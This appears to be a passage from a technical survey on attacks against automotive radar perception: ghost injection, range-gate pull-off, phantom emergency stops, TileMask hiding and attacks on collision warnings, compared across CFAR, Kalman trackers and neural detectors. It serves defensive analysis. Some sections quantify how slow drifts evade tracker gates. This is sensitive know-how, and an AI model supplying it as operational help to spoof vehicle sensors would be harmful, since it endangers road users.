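The victim radar's processing in the MadRadar tests ended with DBSCAN clustering, so the tests did not run the ghosts through a tracker. A tracker has an advantage over CFAR and clustering because it compares frames. A real car moves continuously, its distance changes at the rate its Doppler speed implies, and its echo weakens as it drives away. An attacker has to fake all of this consistently for as long as the ghost is meant to last.

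The two sides disagree about which pipeline enforces these constraints. The classical pipeline has an explicit motion model and a fixed rule for rejecting measurements. A network that reads several frames has no such rule built in, but might learn one that covers more than position.

### Which constraints each pipeline checks

A Kalman tracker uses a gate to check that motion is continuous, rejecting any measurement too far from the predicted position. A multi-frame network such as RODNet can learn something similar because the cars in its training recordings never jump between frames, but its design doesn't guarantee this. If the network recognises cars mainly by their reflection pattern, it might still report one that jumped.

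The agreement between distance and Doppler speed gets less attention. Some trackers use only positions and derive the speed from them, so they never compare it with the Doppler measurement. A tracker that also takes the measured speed as input does compare the two, but only one frame at a time. A network can make the comparison only if its input includes speed. Even then, training does little to teach it, because distance and speed always agree in genuine recordings and the network can find every car in them without learning to reject a mismatch.

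Neither pipeline normally checks whether an echo's power is plausible for its distance. An ordinary Kalman tracker does not include echo power in its state. A network receives both power and distance and could learn how they are related, but nothing guarantees that it will.

This check is also weaker than it sounds, because the strength of a real echo fluctuates a great deal. Blair and Watson (1996), in *Benchmark Problem for Radar Resource Allocation and Tracking Maneuvering Targets*, a US Navy test problem for tracking software, model the fluctuation of an aircraft's echo with the probability density

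p(σ) = (4σ/m²) exp(−2σ/m)

where σ measures how strongly the aircraft reflects at a given moment and m is its average. Under this model, 98% of echoes have between 0.07 and 3.3 times the average strength, a range of about 45 to 1. Received power falls with the fourth power of distance, so moving an object from 20 m to 52 m weakens its echo by the same factor. If cars fluctuate in a similar way, a check on a single frame would catch only crude forgeries. Averaging over many frames would sharpen it, but the radar would still have to tell a distant truck from a nearby motorcycle. A careful attacker can also adjust the power, as Vennam and colleagues did with their ghosts.

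### How a slow drift passes the gate

The earlier example of a tracked car assumed ten frames a second and a standard error of 0.5 m for the difference ν between measured and predicted distance. For a single coordinate, the gate admits a measurement if

ν²/0.5² ≤ 6.63

With this limit, 99% of genuine measurements pass, and the gate extends about 1.3 m to either side of the prediction. A false echo 3 m from the prediction scores 36, so the tracker rejects it. If the false echo instead starts at the car's position and moves away by 0.05 m per frame, the shift scores only 0.01, while ordinary measurement noise scores 1 on average.

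The tracker then corrects its estimate towards the false echo and makes its next prediction from there, so each new measurement falls close to the prediction, well inside the gate. After ten seconds the track is 5 m away from the car.

Doppler speed is an independent measurement of the same movement. Suppose a false echo drifts by 1 m/s while its Doppler speed still matches the real car's. Each frame adds 0.1 m, for a gate score of 0.04. The software can find the mismatch by adding up the Doppler speed over time and comparing the result with the change in measured distance. That change is the difference between two distances, each with a standard error of 0.5 m, so its standard error is 0.5 × √2, or 0.71 m. The mismatch could easily be noise after one second, when it is 1.4 standard deviations, but not after five seconds, when it is 7.

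A Kalman tracker with Doppler input doesn't perform this test automatically. If the Doppler measurement fixes its speed estimate, each frame adds 0.1 m to the gap between the prediction and the false echo, and each correction removes 64% of the gap. The gap settles at 0.1/0.64, or 0.16 m, which scores 0.1. Only a check over a longer time window catches the drift, and a designer has to add that check separately. Fitting a straight line to all the distances in the window would make it more sensitive. With independent errors, the mismatch would then reach 2.1 standard deviations after one second and 21 after five.

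A real radar would do worse than this because the strongest reflection can move from a car's bumper to its wheels, and a constant error of 0.1 m/s in the Doppler speed adds up to 0.5 m in five seconds. The check also needs a longer history than some networks use. The Delft detector takes three consecutive radar cubes, which span 0.2 seconds at ten frames a second. In that time the false echo drifts 0.2 m, or 0.3 standard deviations.

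But even a simple version would stop some attacks. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, by Rony Komissarov and Avishai Wool, discusses one from an earlier experiment on a Lincoln MKZ test car. The attackers tried to imitate speed by changing the false distance from one interval to the next. Modern radars measure speed separately, so the measured speed would contradict the changing distance.

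### Range-gate pull-off

Military jammers have long used slow drift against radars that track a single aircraft. Such a radar examines only the range gate, a short stretch of distances around the target's predicted position. In range-gate pull-off, the aircraft repeats each radar pulse, at first with so little delay that the false echo coincides with the real one. It then gradually lengthens the delay, so the false echo appears to move further away.

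*AWSPNet* (2025), a paper on a neural network that suppresses jamming, divides the attack into stand-off, pulling and closing periods. During the pulling period, the tracker follows the false echo because it is stronger than the real one. In the closing period, the jammer switches off, so the radar loses its target and has to search again.

Blair and Watson simulate two versions. If the aircraft is at distance R, the false echo appears at

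R + v(t − t₀) or R + ½a(t − t₀)²

with v = 100 m/s and a = 10 m/s². Both versions move the false echo by 2 km in 20 seconds. The range gate is about 1.6 km long and centred on the tracker's prediction, and the radar misses the aircraft once the prediction is wrong by more than 775 m. A tracker that followed the false echo exactly would reach that point after 7.8 seconds in the linear version and after 12.4 seconds in the accelerating one.

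The accelerating version takes longer, but it moves the false echo by only 0.05 m in the first tenth of a second, compared with 10 m for the linear version. The gate in the car example would reject the linear version at once and accept the start of the accelerating one.

Hand-designed trackers can withstand pull-off, at least in simulation. The Navy benchmark allows trackers to lose at most 4% of tracks. The tracker in *IMMPDAF for radar management and tracking benchmark with ECM* (Kirubarajan, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 1998) stayed within this limit while measuring the target only once every 2.5 seconds on average. It runs several motion models in parallel, weights measurements by their probability, and includes specific countermeasures against pull-off. But the benchmark specifies the jammer's behaviour in advance, so it doesn't test trackers against an adaptive attacker.

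More recent simulations show that a tracker can fail when its assumptions about false echoes are wrong. *Mitigation of Radar Range Deception Jamming Using Random Finite Sets* (Calatrava, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2024) compared trackers that received an average of 20 random false alarms per scan in addition to the target and the jammer. The unprotected tracker could keep several hypotheses about which measurement was the target, but it assumed that all the others were random false alarms. The jammer led this tracker away from the target by moving its false echo at only 0.5 to 5 m/s.

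The protected tracker also expected a false echo at the position

p + b·r

where p is the target's position, r the direction from the radar to the target, and b the extra distance that the jammer adds. The tracker estimated b along with the target's position and speed. It kept following the target in simulations with up to two simultaneous pull-off attacks, and in the single-attack tests it reduced the position error by up to 20 m. It did this from positions alone, without using Doppler speed or echo strength. This is good evidence that a hand-designed tracker can resist a drifting echo if its designer has anticipated one.

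The protection works only if the false echo lies beyond the target, because the tracker gives no weight to hypotheses in which b is negative. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025), a survey of military methods, also describes pull-in, which makes the target seem closer. Calatrava and colleagues exclude pull-in because radar engineers usually assume that the radar varies its pulses, which would prevent a jammer from sending an echo before the real one arrives. Car radars often vary their pulses less. MadRadar predicted the start of the next frame well enough to place ghosts at chosen distances, so pull-in is a realistic threat to car radars. Under pull-in, a tracker that always treated the more distant of two echoes as false would probably follow the wrong one.

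Unlike these military radars, a car radar searches the whole map in every frame, so it still detects the real car after the track has drifted away and can start a new track for it. Pull-off alone would then leave two tracked objects. To leave only the false one, the attacker also has to hide the real car, as MadRadar's translation attack does.

### A phantom emergency stop

The 2025 survey also describes a form of pull-off that shifts distance and speed together, against radars that measure both. Komissarov and Wool developed a version for car radar. The attacker drives in front of the victim and sets the false distance and speed through the timing and phase of transmitted chirps, as MadRadar does, and so can make the two agree. The attack assumes the attacker knows the radar's settings.

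In one scenario, the car in front appeared to brake at 10 m/s². The measured distance fell from 60 m to zero in about 3.5 seconds, and the measured speed changed by 120 km/h to match. In the other, the car appeared to accelerate away at the same rate although it was still 60 m ahead. Komissarov and Wool ran each scenario 15 times, and the intended distances and speeds lay within the error range of the victim's measurements.

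They did not test a tracker, but the gate formula can be used to roughly estimate how one would respond. If the tracker keeps up with the changing speed, a car braking at 10 m/s² deviates from the constant-speed prediction by ½ × 10 × 0.1², or 0.05 m, in each frame. The gate score is again about 0.01. A Doppler check over several seconds would find nothing wrong either. A motion model strict enough to reject the phantom would also reject a real emergency stop.

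The experiment was much easier for the attacker than an attack on a road would be. The two radios worked at 1 GHz, and a cable carried the attacker's signal to the victim without any echo from a real car. The radar swept only 28 MHz, which made its range cells 5.4 m long, too coarse to show close agreement between distance and speed. On a road, the car in front would keep returning its own echo. Komissarov and Wool expect the attacker's signal to overpower that echo because the signal travels the distance only once. CFAR could still detect both once they were far enough apart, and the tracker would then have to select one.

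They suggest a check on signal strength that is unrelated to distance. Their attacker listens to a few chirps before transmitting, so a weak start followed by much stronger chirps could reveal the attack, although bad weather or a fading signal might look similar. The radar could also give each chirp a random phase, which would disrupt the forged speed. That would not stop a device like the one Vennam and colleagues built, because it returns the radar's own chirps with their random phases intact.

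### Planning ahead against a Kalman filter

Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020) worked out how to steer a Kalman filter over many steps in *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*. The warning system combines camera and radar measurements of the vehicle ahead in one filter. The attack changes only the camera measurements, although the same method could be applied to radar measurements. The attacker needs to know the filter's parameters.

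The system shows a red light if the vehicle ahead is approaching at speed v and is closer than

1.2v + v²/0.8g

where g is 9.8 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this distance is about 25 m. The attacker looks for the smallest total change in the measurements that produces the wrong light during a chosen interval without changing the lights before it. Future measurements are unknown, so the attacker predicts them from the current state, plans all the changes, applies only the first, and plans again at the next step.

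In one simulation, the victim drove at 27 m/s behind a car travelling at 17 m/s. The attack delayed the red light by half a second. The driver, who needed 1.2 seconds to react, started braking 9.6 m from the car ahead instead of 14.6 m. Slowing to that car's speed required a gap of 12.8 m, so the cars collided. The attacker suppressed all ten targeted warnings with 1.25 seconds of preparation before the red light was due, and nine without preparation. In the other simulation, false warnings made the victim brake in front of a following car, and the cars collided only if the attacker had time to prepare.

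Ma and colleagues left out the step that assigns measurements to tracks, so the false measurements never had to pass a gate. To suppress all ten warnings, the attacker needed to change a measurement by up to 18 (metres for distance, metres per second for speed). Most of the change was in speed. The camera data would have shown the car pulling away while the radar showed it approaching at 10 m/s. A gate on speed, or a simple comparison of the two sensors, would probably have caught this.

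The experiment therefore shows that a Kalman filter averages contradictory measurements if nothing removes them first, but not how well a complete tracker would have performed. An adaptive attacker could treat the gate as another limit when planning the attack and spread the changes over more steps. When Ma and colleagues tightened the limit on each change, the attacker started earlier, but some warnings still came through at limits below 18.

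### From single frames to tracks

Most of the attack success rates in the literature count single frames, but a car brakes for tracks. If the radar detects an object with probability p in each frame, and the frames are independent, a rule that requires three detections in five frames confirms it with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The table applies this to detection rates from the attacks described earlier. The last column is for a tracker that runs at ten frames a second and deletes a track after three misses in a row. Such a tracker deletes a track after an average of (1 − q³)/(pq³) frames, where q = 1 − p.

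| Detection rate per frame | Five-frame windows that confirm a track | Average life of an existing track |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (RODNet without an attack) | 99.9% | 14 minutes |
| 56% (robot with mmVeil's reflectors) | 61% | 1.9 s |
| 20% (RODNet against TileMask at 2 to 8 m) | 6% | 0.5 s |
| 7% (RODNet against TileMask overall) | 0.3% | 0.3 s |

The rule works well against brief ghosts. A ghost that appears in only two frames never becomes a confirmed track, and one that appears at random in 20% of frames rarely does. The rule offers little protection against persistent ghosts. MadRadar's moving ghost appeared in more than 90% of attacked frames in simulation, which would be enough to confirm it in 99% of windows.

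In a persistent hiding attack such as TileMask, the same rule helps the attacker by discarding the few detections that remain. A system that braked after a single detection would have been more likely to brake for the car, but it would also have braked for every false alarm.

Real frames are not independent, though. The tiled panels keep the same shape and move with the car, so if they hide it in one frame, they will probably hide it in the next. The overall rate of 7% doesn't describe any part of the approach, because all the detections came from within 8 m. RODNet also links frames because it takes short sequences as input, so one unusual map can affect several outputs.

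In the extreme case where all five frames in a window have the same result, the confirmation rule changes nothing and the probabilities are 95%, 56%, 20% and 7%. Long runs of detections would therefore make a heavily hidden car easier to confirm than the table suggests. That may not help much against TileMask, since a car at 50 km/h covers the stretch from 8 m to 2 m in 0.43 seconds, or about four frames.

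An attack's effect also depends on whether a track already exists. A new track needs three detections in five frames, while an existing one survives on one detection in every three frames. Panels on the car from the start can prevent a track from forming. An attacker who starts transmitting later, as MadRadar can, has to suppress detections of the car for several frames in a row before the tracker drops the track. Until then, the tracker keeps predicting the car's position.

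Designers can lengthen this period. At a detection rate of 7%, allowing ten misses in a row instead of three extends the average life of a track from 0.3 to 1.5 seconds. But without detections, the tracker relies only on its prediction. If the hidden car brakes at 7 m/s² for 1.5 seconds, a constant-speed prediction will be about 8 m off. Ghost tracks would also last longer after an attack ended.

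Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, describe the same effect for cameras. They argue that Kalman tracking makes attacks on object detectors harder, because an attack can remove a track only if it lasts longer than the permitted number of misses. They also argue that strong attacks that work in many consecutive frames still succeed. Their argument agrees with the calculation above but covers only the removal of tracks.

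Once a track exists, any measurement that passes the gate, including a false echo, can change it immediately, without waiting for three detections. Pull-off attacks exploit this. An attacker who wants a car to brake may therefore do better to take over a real vehicle's track than to create a ghost on an empty road.

### Learned trackers under attack

TileMask hid the car from RODNet, even though RODNet combines detection with some information about motion. The echo of panels on a real car satisfies all the motion constraints, so the failure doesn't mean that the network ignored motion. These constraints can expose a false object but are of little use against a hiding attack that travels with a real object.

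Unlike RODNet, a learned tracker also uses a network to link objects from frame to frame. Experiments with cameras show that such links can be fragile. In *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked complete tracking systems for pedestrians. They expected this to be difficult because the linking step tolerates occasional detection errors, but they made the trackers switch people's identities in more than 95% of cases by altering four video frames on average.

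The persistence that protects a track from a few misses can thus help an attacker, because an error in the links may remain after the attack has stopped. On a road, a mistaken identity would be less serious than a missing car, because the tracker would still report an object. The mistake could still matter if the tracker gave the car another vehicle's speed history.

*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) describes two earlier camera attacks that resemble radar spoofing. One uses a printed patch to shift an object's detected outline opposite to its true movement until the tracker loses the object, much as pull-off does with a delayed echo. The other erases the real outline and adds false ones around it, each of which starts a new track. When the real outline returns, the tracker assigns it to one of these tracks. MadRadar's hiding and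 ghost signals could in principle do the same to a radar tracker.

The camera results are only a rough guide to radar. A camera tracker can tell people apart by clothing, colour and texture. Radar provides much less detail, so a learned radar tracker would have to rely more on position and speed. That might make small changes in appearance less effective as an attack and false motion more effective. It is also much easier to change the pixels of a stored video than to produce a precise change in a radar map at the right moment.

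Camera research has also produced defences for learned trackers. *Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) estimates the disturbance an attacker has added to a video and removes its effect before tracking. *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* (2024) adds a network that cleans both the image of the target object and the area where the tracker searches for it. The paper reports that this also works against adaptive attackers. Both defences assume that the real object is still in the image under a small disturbance. A pull-off echo is a complete signal, often stronger than the real one, so a network that removes small disturbances would probably leave it in place.

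## Pipelines that mix learned and hand-designed stages

A radar pipeline can use a network for some steps and hand-designed rules for the others. *Radar Object Detection* (Zhou, López-Benítez et al., 2022) gives an overview of networks that estimate the noise for CFAR, replace the threshold, calculate angles or classify the points that CFAR reports. The network's position in the pipeline largely determines how an attack affects the system, because each stage can use only the output of the previous one.

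### A network that classifies CFAR points

RTCNet, one of the networks in the overview, cuts a small cube out of the radar data around each CFAR point and classifies the contents. The cube still contains the weak cells that CFAR would discard, so the network could reject an injected echo that passed the threshold. But it never examines places where CFAR found nothing, and Zhou and colleagues note that CFAR limits the network's detection performance.

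The probability that such a system reports a car is the probability that CFAR detects it, multiplied by the probability that the network then accepts it. If these are 88% and 95%, the system reports 84% of cars. When interference cuts CFAR's detection rate to 6%, as in the earlier example of a raised background, the system can report at most 6% of cars, whichever network it uses.

A designer can lower the threshold and use the network to remove the extra false detections. In the same example, with 16 reference cells, letting one noise cell in 100 pass instead of one in 10,000 raises detection behind the interference from 6% to 29%, but it also raises the number of false detections in a 256-by-256-cell map from about 7 to about 650. Mahovic (2025), in *Exploring Optimization and Cross-Modal Learning for Radar Target Detection in Range-Doppler Maps*, found the same kind of trade-off between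 sensitivity and false alarms when tuning three CFAR variants for car radar.

The network's developer may be unable to change CFAR. According to Zhou and colleagues' overview, CFAR usually runs on the radar chip's own signal processor, which restricts the choice of method. CA-CFAR is common because it is efficient, while newer high-resolution chips support OS-CFAR. A network added to an older chip may therefore have CA-CFAR's vulnerability to a few strong echoes.

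Many classical pipelines also discard stationary detections before clustering, because a low-resolution radar can't separate them from clutter. A classifier placed after that filter would receive no points from a parked car, with or without an attack.

Such a classifier may also be poor at checking an object's shape. The overview describes how Scheiner and colleagues searched through 98 hand-designed features of radar clusters. Distance and Doppler features proved most useful, and the search usually dropped those based on angle and shape, probably because the angular resolution was low. A classifier that relies on distance and speed is using the two quantities that a spoofing device controls best.

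The network introduces its own errors, such as those Hadad and colleagues induced in R-PointNet. These errors are most harmful when the network is allowed to delete clusters it classifies as clutter, because an attacker who fools it can then hide a car that CFAR detected correctly.

### A network followed by a Kalman tracker

Running the network directly on the radar maps removes the bottleneck at the detection threshold. *Machine Learning Models for Improved Tracking from Range-Doppler Map Images* (2024) compares two systems that use the same hand-designed tracker, which maintains several possible assignments of detections to objects. One system finds targets with a network and estimates the uncertainty of each measurement with another network, while the other finds targets with CFAR and gives every measurement the same uncertainty. The learned version gave the tracker fewer false positives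 and better uncertainty estimates.

The tracker can remove brief ghosts that the network lets through, but it can't restore a car that the network misses frame after frame, so TileMask would remain effective.

Learned uncertainty may also give an attacker a way to influence the gate. In the earlier tracking example, the standard error was 0.4 m for the prediction and 0.3 m for the measurement, and a false echo 3 m from the prediction scored 36 against a limit of 6.63. If an attacker could make the network report a measurement error of 1.2 m, the score would be

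3² / (0.4² + 1.2²) = 5.6

and the echo would pass. The damage would be small at first, because the tracker gives such an uncertain measurement a weight of only 0.1 and moves its estimate by 0.3 m. False confidence could do more harm to an existing track. With a reported error of 0.05 m, a false echo inside the gate would get a weight of 0.98 instead of 0.64. These figures come from the tracking formulas, not from a demonstrated attack, and a designer could limit the danger by setting a minimum and a maximum for the uncertainty that the network may report.

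Replacing the Kalman filter as well does not necessarily help. In *Deep Learning-Based Robust Multi-Object Tracking* (2024), which combines radar with a camera, a recurrent network predicted motion no better than a Kalman filter did. The paper attributes this to the filter updating its state with every new detection, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. That can't be the whole reason, because a recurrent network's memory also changes with each input. Still, the result gives designers little reason to replace a filter whose gate they can calculate in advance.

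### A network running beside CFAR

A network can also process the same radar map as CFAR, so that each provides a check on the other. The system then needs a rule for combining their detections, such as requiring both to agree or accepting a detection from either.

| CFAR reports an object | Network reports an object | Both must agree | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Object | Object |
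| Yes | No | Nothing | Object |
| No | Yes | Nothing | Object |
| No | No | Nothing | Nothing |

Requiring both detectors to agree reduces false objects but increases misses, and accepting a detection from either one does the reverse. If each detector reports a false object in 5% of frames and their errors are independent, both do so in 0.25% of frames and at least one does in 9.75%.

The next table applies the two rules to attacks. Its rates come from earlier examples and experiments on different radars, and the entries marked as assumed are guesses, so it only illustrates the rules.

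| Situation | CFAR reports | Network reports | Both must agree | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car, no attack | 88% | 95% | 84% | 99% |
| Real car, interference against CFAR | 6% | 95% (assumed) | 6% | 95% |
| Real car, tiled panels against the network | 88% (assumed) | 7% | 6% | 89% |
| Ghost car | 90% | 10% (assumed) | 9% | 91% |

When a pipeline combines CFAR with a neural network detector, how many of the two an attacker must fool depends on the combination rule and the goal of the attack. If the pipeline reports an object only when both detect it, an attacker must fool both to create a ghost object but only one to hide a real car. If a detection from either is enough, the attacker must fool both to hide the car but only one to create a ghost.

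Even then, the two sets of constraints may not conflict. A strong forgery with a car-like reflection pattern satisfies both CFAR and the network. Absorbing material helps hide a car from both detectors because it weakens their input. An adaptive attacker could also add the CFAR threshold to the optimisation that TileMask runs against the network.

The detectors share an antenna and a signal, so their errors won't be independent. If each has a 5% error rate, both could report the same false object in anywhere from 0 to 5% of frames. At the upper end, the second detector brings no improvement.

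A designer could treat disagreement between the detectors as a warning instead of choosing one of the two rules. At the rates in the table, the detectors disagree about an ordinary car in 16% of frames, so a single disagreement means little. At least eight disagreements in ten frames would occur by chance in about one window in 80,000 if frames were independent, but in 92% of windows during the interference attack. False warnings would be more common in practice because real echoes stay weak for several frames at a time. The warning wouldn't show whether a car is there, but the vehicle could respond by slowing down or relying more on its camera.

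Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, argue for running a learned and a classical detector together, in their case to find small targets at sea. They train the network only on recordings without targets. It compresses each radar return and rebuilds it, and a large rebuilding error indicates something other than ordinary clutter. Their classical detector compares the return with the signal expected from a target, after correcting for the clutter nearby. The system converts each score into a p-value, the probability that clutter alone would score at least as high, and adds the logarithms with weights w₁ and w₂:

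T = −w₁ log p₁ − w₂ log p₂

Rouzoumka and colleagues then use data without targets to set the detection threshold for T. They want the classical detector to dominate where the clutter fits its statistical model, and the network to help where it doesn't. They report that the combination was more robust in strongly irregular clutter.

This sum is a compromise between requiring both detectors to agree and accepting a detection from either. With equal weights, p-values of 0.000001 and 0.5 count as much as two p-values of about 0.0007. An extreme enough score from one detector can therefore override the other, and an attacker who wants to create a ghost target could concentrate on producing one such score.

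The choice of training data matters even more here. A network trained only on clutter treats any unfamiliar return, including a spoofed one, as a possible target. It can't check whether the echo has the reflection pattern of a real target. To reject ghost cars, the second detector would have to learn what real cars look like, as RODNet does.

Combining learned and hand-designed stages has been proposed as a way to handle difficult clutter. Its benefit against an attacker is inferred from the pipeline's structure, as is the benefit of putting a tracker after a network. Evidence that learned and CFAR detectors fail in different cases makes the inference more plausible. In *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026), a network clearly outperformed CA-CFAR overall once its training data included harder examples, but CA-CFAR still detected the weakest echoes more often. An attacker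 who weakened a car's echo might therefore hide the car from a network like this one before hiding it from CA-CFAR.

A cross-check also has to arrive in time. Leitgeb and colleagues report that preparing one frame for RADE-Net took 1.1 seconds before any optimization, which would be a delay of 11 frames at ten frames a second.

### Training a network to hold its false alarm rate

Researchers have tried to give networks CFAR's main property, a constant false alarm rate, instead of adding CFAR to them. Suppose a detector reports every cell with a power above 9.2. If the noise has a mean power of 1, one noise cell in 10,000 causes a false alarm. If the noise power doubles and the threshold stays the same, one in 100 does. A network might learn to adapt to the noise as CFAR does, but ordinary training doesn't require it. In most of the experiments in *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm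 Rate* (Diskin, Okun and Wiesel, 2022), the false alarm rates of learned detectors changed considerably with the noise conditions.

Their method, CFARnet, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

average of L(T(x), y) + βR

T(x) is the network's score for a measurement x, y says whether a target is present, and L is the ordinary classification error. β sets the importance of the penalty R, which compares the scores that the network gives under different noise conditions when no target is present. For scores X from one condition and Y from another, the difference is

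d(X, Y) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

Here E is an average, X′ and Y′ are further scores from the same conditions as X and Y, and k measures how similar two scores are. If scores from loud noise are as similar to scores from quiet noise as scores within each group are to one another, the terms cancel. R sums these differences over pairs of noise conditions, so the penalty is lowest when the network's scores have the same distribution in every condition. A single threshold then gives the same false alarm rate in all of them.

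Diskin and colleagues tested this on a simple problem, in which the detector must decide from several samples whether a constant signal is present in noise of unknown strength. The classical solution divides the square of the samples' sum by the sum of their squares. Doubling every sample multiplies both quantities by four, so the strength of the noise cancels out. With Gaussian noise, an ordinary network was about as accurate as this formula, but its false alarm rate depended on the noise strength. The network with the penalty was about as accurate too, and its false alarm rate was nearly constant.

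They then drew one noise sample in ten, on average, from a distribution with ten times the usual standard deviation. Both networks now detected targets much better than the classical formula, which assumes Gaussian noise. The penalty kept the false alarm rate nearly constant but slightly reduced accuracy. The later paper *CFARnet* (2024) proves that the best detector under this constraint becomes equivalent to the classical likelihood-ratio test in the limit of large samples, and describes the method as a flexible trade-off between accuracy and a constant false alarm rate.

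Researchers at the radar maker Thales and Université Paris-Dauphine set a target for the number of false alarms instead. Lallouet, Cazenave and colleagues, in *Loss Function Design For Training Robust Radar Detectors Using Deep Learning*, add the penalty

λ((F − s)/s)²

where F is the number of false alarms in a training map, s the permitted number and λ a weight. The penalty also applies when F is too low, because a network could otherwise satisfy the limit by hardly reporting anything. On 20,000 simulated maps with one target and thermal noise, this network had the highest detection probability of the methods compared. Its false alarm probability was 0.57 in ten million, against 1.64 in ten million for CFAR. Lallouet and colleagues acknowledge that training enforces the limit but nothing guarantees it once the network is in use.

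A more cautious design keeps the classical decision rule and uses a network only to estimate the background. *A Neural Network CFAR Detector Based on Local Clutter Power Estimation* (2026) does this for a long-range coastal radar. *Hermitian Positive Definite Neural Networks for Matrix-CFAR Geometric Signal Detection* (Chen, Sato and Peng, 2026) describes each cell by a covariance matrix, which records how the samples in its signal are related. A network combines the matrices of the reference cells into one typical matrix, and the detector reports a target if the tested cell's matrix differs from it by more than a threshold set using simulations without targets. The network was trained only on simulated clutter, but on real sea clutter most versions detected targets at least as well as the slower classical calculation.

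The design still depends on the reference cells, which an attacker can fill. Some versions train the network to reproduce a median, which resists extreme values, but the network's last step is an ordinary average. Chen, Sato and Peng report that the design remained robust in their tests, but the formula does not limit the influence of one very strong echo. Such an echo could make an empty cell look unusual, or make a cell with a similar echo look normal.

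### Why a guarantee about noise does not cover an attacker

CFAR keeps the false alarm rate constant only under the noise conditions its designer considered, and even accidental interference can change the rate. *Distribution Bounds on the Conditional ROC in a Poisson Field of Interferers* (2025) models radars among randomly placed sources of interference and warns that the usual thresholds may no longer hold, because they control only the average false alarm rate. If 99 places in 100 produced no false alarms and the last produced one false alarm per 100 cells, the average would still be one in 10,000. An attacker can deliberately create the conditions of that last place.

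A ghost attack can succeed without breaking the false-alarm guarantee, because the forged echo is a signal rather than one of the modelled kinds of noise, and the detector was trained to report signals. The guarantee doesn't cover hiding attacks because, as in ordinary CFAR, it applies only to false alarms.

A designer could add forged echoes to the conditions that count as "no target" and train the network to hold its false-alarm rate there too. This would cover only the forgeries in the training data, and an adaptive attacker would look for others. It would also make the network miss more real targets as the forgeries improved. If a forged echo were indistinguishable from a real car's, a network that accepted only one forgery in 10,000 would also detect only one real car in 10,000.

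## What the published comparisons can and cannot show

No published study seems to have run the same attack on a CFAR pipeline and on a neural network that detects road users by radar, so both views rely on separate experiments. The table shows which combinations of attack and pipeline researchers have tested. Its last row covers objects that an optimiser shaped to mislead a trained network. "None found" means that a short search found no study, though it may have missed some.

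| Attack | CFAR, with or without clustering | CFAR and clustering, with tracking | Learned detector | Learned detector, with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected ghost | Hunt and colleagues; Ordean and Garcia | None found | Zhu and colleagues (to hide a car) | None found |
| Injected clutter | Hunt and colleagues; Ordean and Garcia | None found | None found | None found |
| Passive object | Akinwale and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | None found | Zhu and colleagues (plain metal boards) | None found |
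| Optimised object | None found | None found | Zhu and colleagues (TileMask) | None found |

Ordean and Garcia appear in the second row because their injected signals also bias CFAR's noise estimate, which helps remove real objects from its detections. Both tracking columns are empty. Researchers have attacked trackers with simulated measurements or altered camera data, but apparently not trackers that take their input from a car-radar detector.

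Two rows have entries for both CFAR and a learned detector, but the detectors were tested against different attacks. Hunt and colleagues created ghosts, whereas Zhu and colleagues injected a false echo to hide a parked car. For passive objects, the CFAR tests used tags or a ring of rotating reflectors, and the network test used two flat boards.

### The closest head-to-head test

Dorje and colleagues attacked both classical and learned algorithms, but in near-field imaging. Their radar operated at 76 to 81 GHz, as car radars do, and measured an object from 31,250 positions across a 25 cm square, at a distance of 23 cm. A second radar near the object transmitted the attack signal. They isolated that signal by comparing recordings made with and without it, then simulated attacks on five algorithms of each kind.

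One attack was meant to produce a blank image, and the other an image of a different object. For every algorithm, each average in the table covers ten attempts on each of ten objects. Power is relative to the radar's own signal, and a similarity of 1 means identical images.

| Attack | Algorithms | Attack power | Similarity to the attacker's image | Similarity to the true image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
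| Hide the object | Classical | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Hide the object | Learned | 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Replace the object | Classical | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Replace the object | Learned | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Hiding an object from the networks took 20 times as much power as hiding it from the classical algorithms, and the object was still hidden less well. One network accounts for much of this gap. Attacking it took 12.5 times the radar's power, compared with an average of 2.6 times for the other four. It is also the least purely learned of the five, since it copies the steps of a classical iterative algorithm and learns only part of each step. Even so, attacking any of the networks took at least three times as much power as attacking any classical algorithm. In the replacement attack, the ranges for the two groups nearly meet, at 1.18 for the most easily attacked network and 0.90 for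 the most resistant classical algorithm.

When Dorje and colleagues limited the attack to a tenth of the radar's power, all five networks produced images closer to the true object than to a blank. Replacing the true object with a false one still worked against one network, a vision transformer, whose output resembled the false object (0.60) more than the true one (0.35).

One reason to be careful with this result is that the classical and learned algorithms may not have processed comparable signals. Three of the networks worked only on simulated data because their developers had trained them on it.

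The other reason is that a stronger attack on the networks may have been possible. In the paper's signal model, the attacker knows the genuine echo and controls the strength and phase of the false signal at every position, so it could transmit the exact opposite of that echo. All ten algorithms would then receive an almost empty measurement, and the power required for a given scene would be the same for each. The networks' higher figures could mean that gradient descent missed this solution or that a network still outputs an object when it receives almost nothing, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

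Imaging also differs greatly from driving. A full scan can take hours, and there are no missed detections or false alarms to count.

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested camera-radar fusion, but they did not compare learned perception with a classical pipeline either. They altered radar point clouds from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, so the radar's detection stage had already run. All five systems they attacked used neural networks, and only two detected objects, while the other three estimated depth.

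### Why the headline numbers cannot be ranked

TileMask hid a car from RODNet in 93% of frames, and mmVeil hid a robot from CFAR in 44%. The experiments also differ in almost every other respect, so these rates don't show that CFAR is about twice as robust.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What counts as success | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TileMask (Zhu and colleagues) | The network and the radar settings | RODNet misses the car in a frame | Road, 2 to 20 m |
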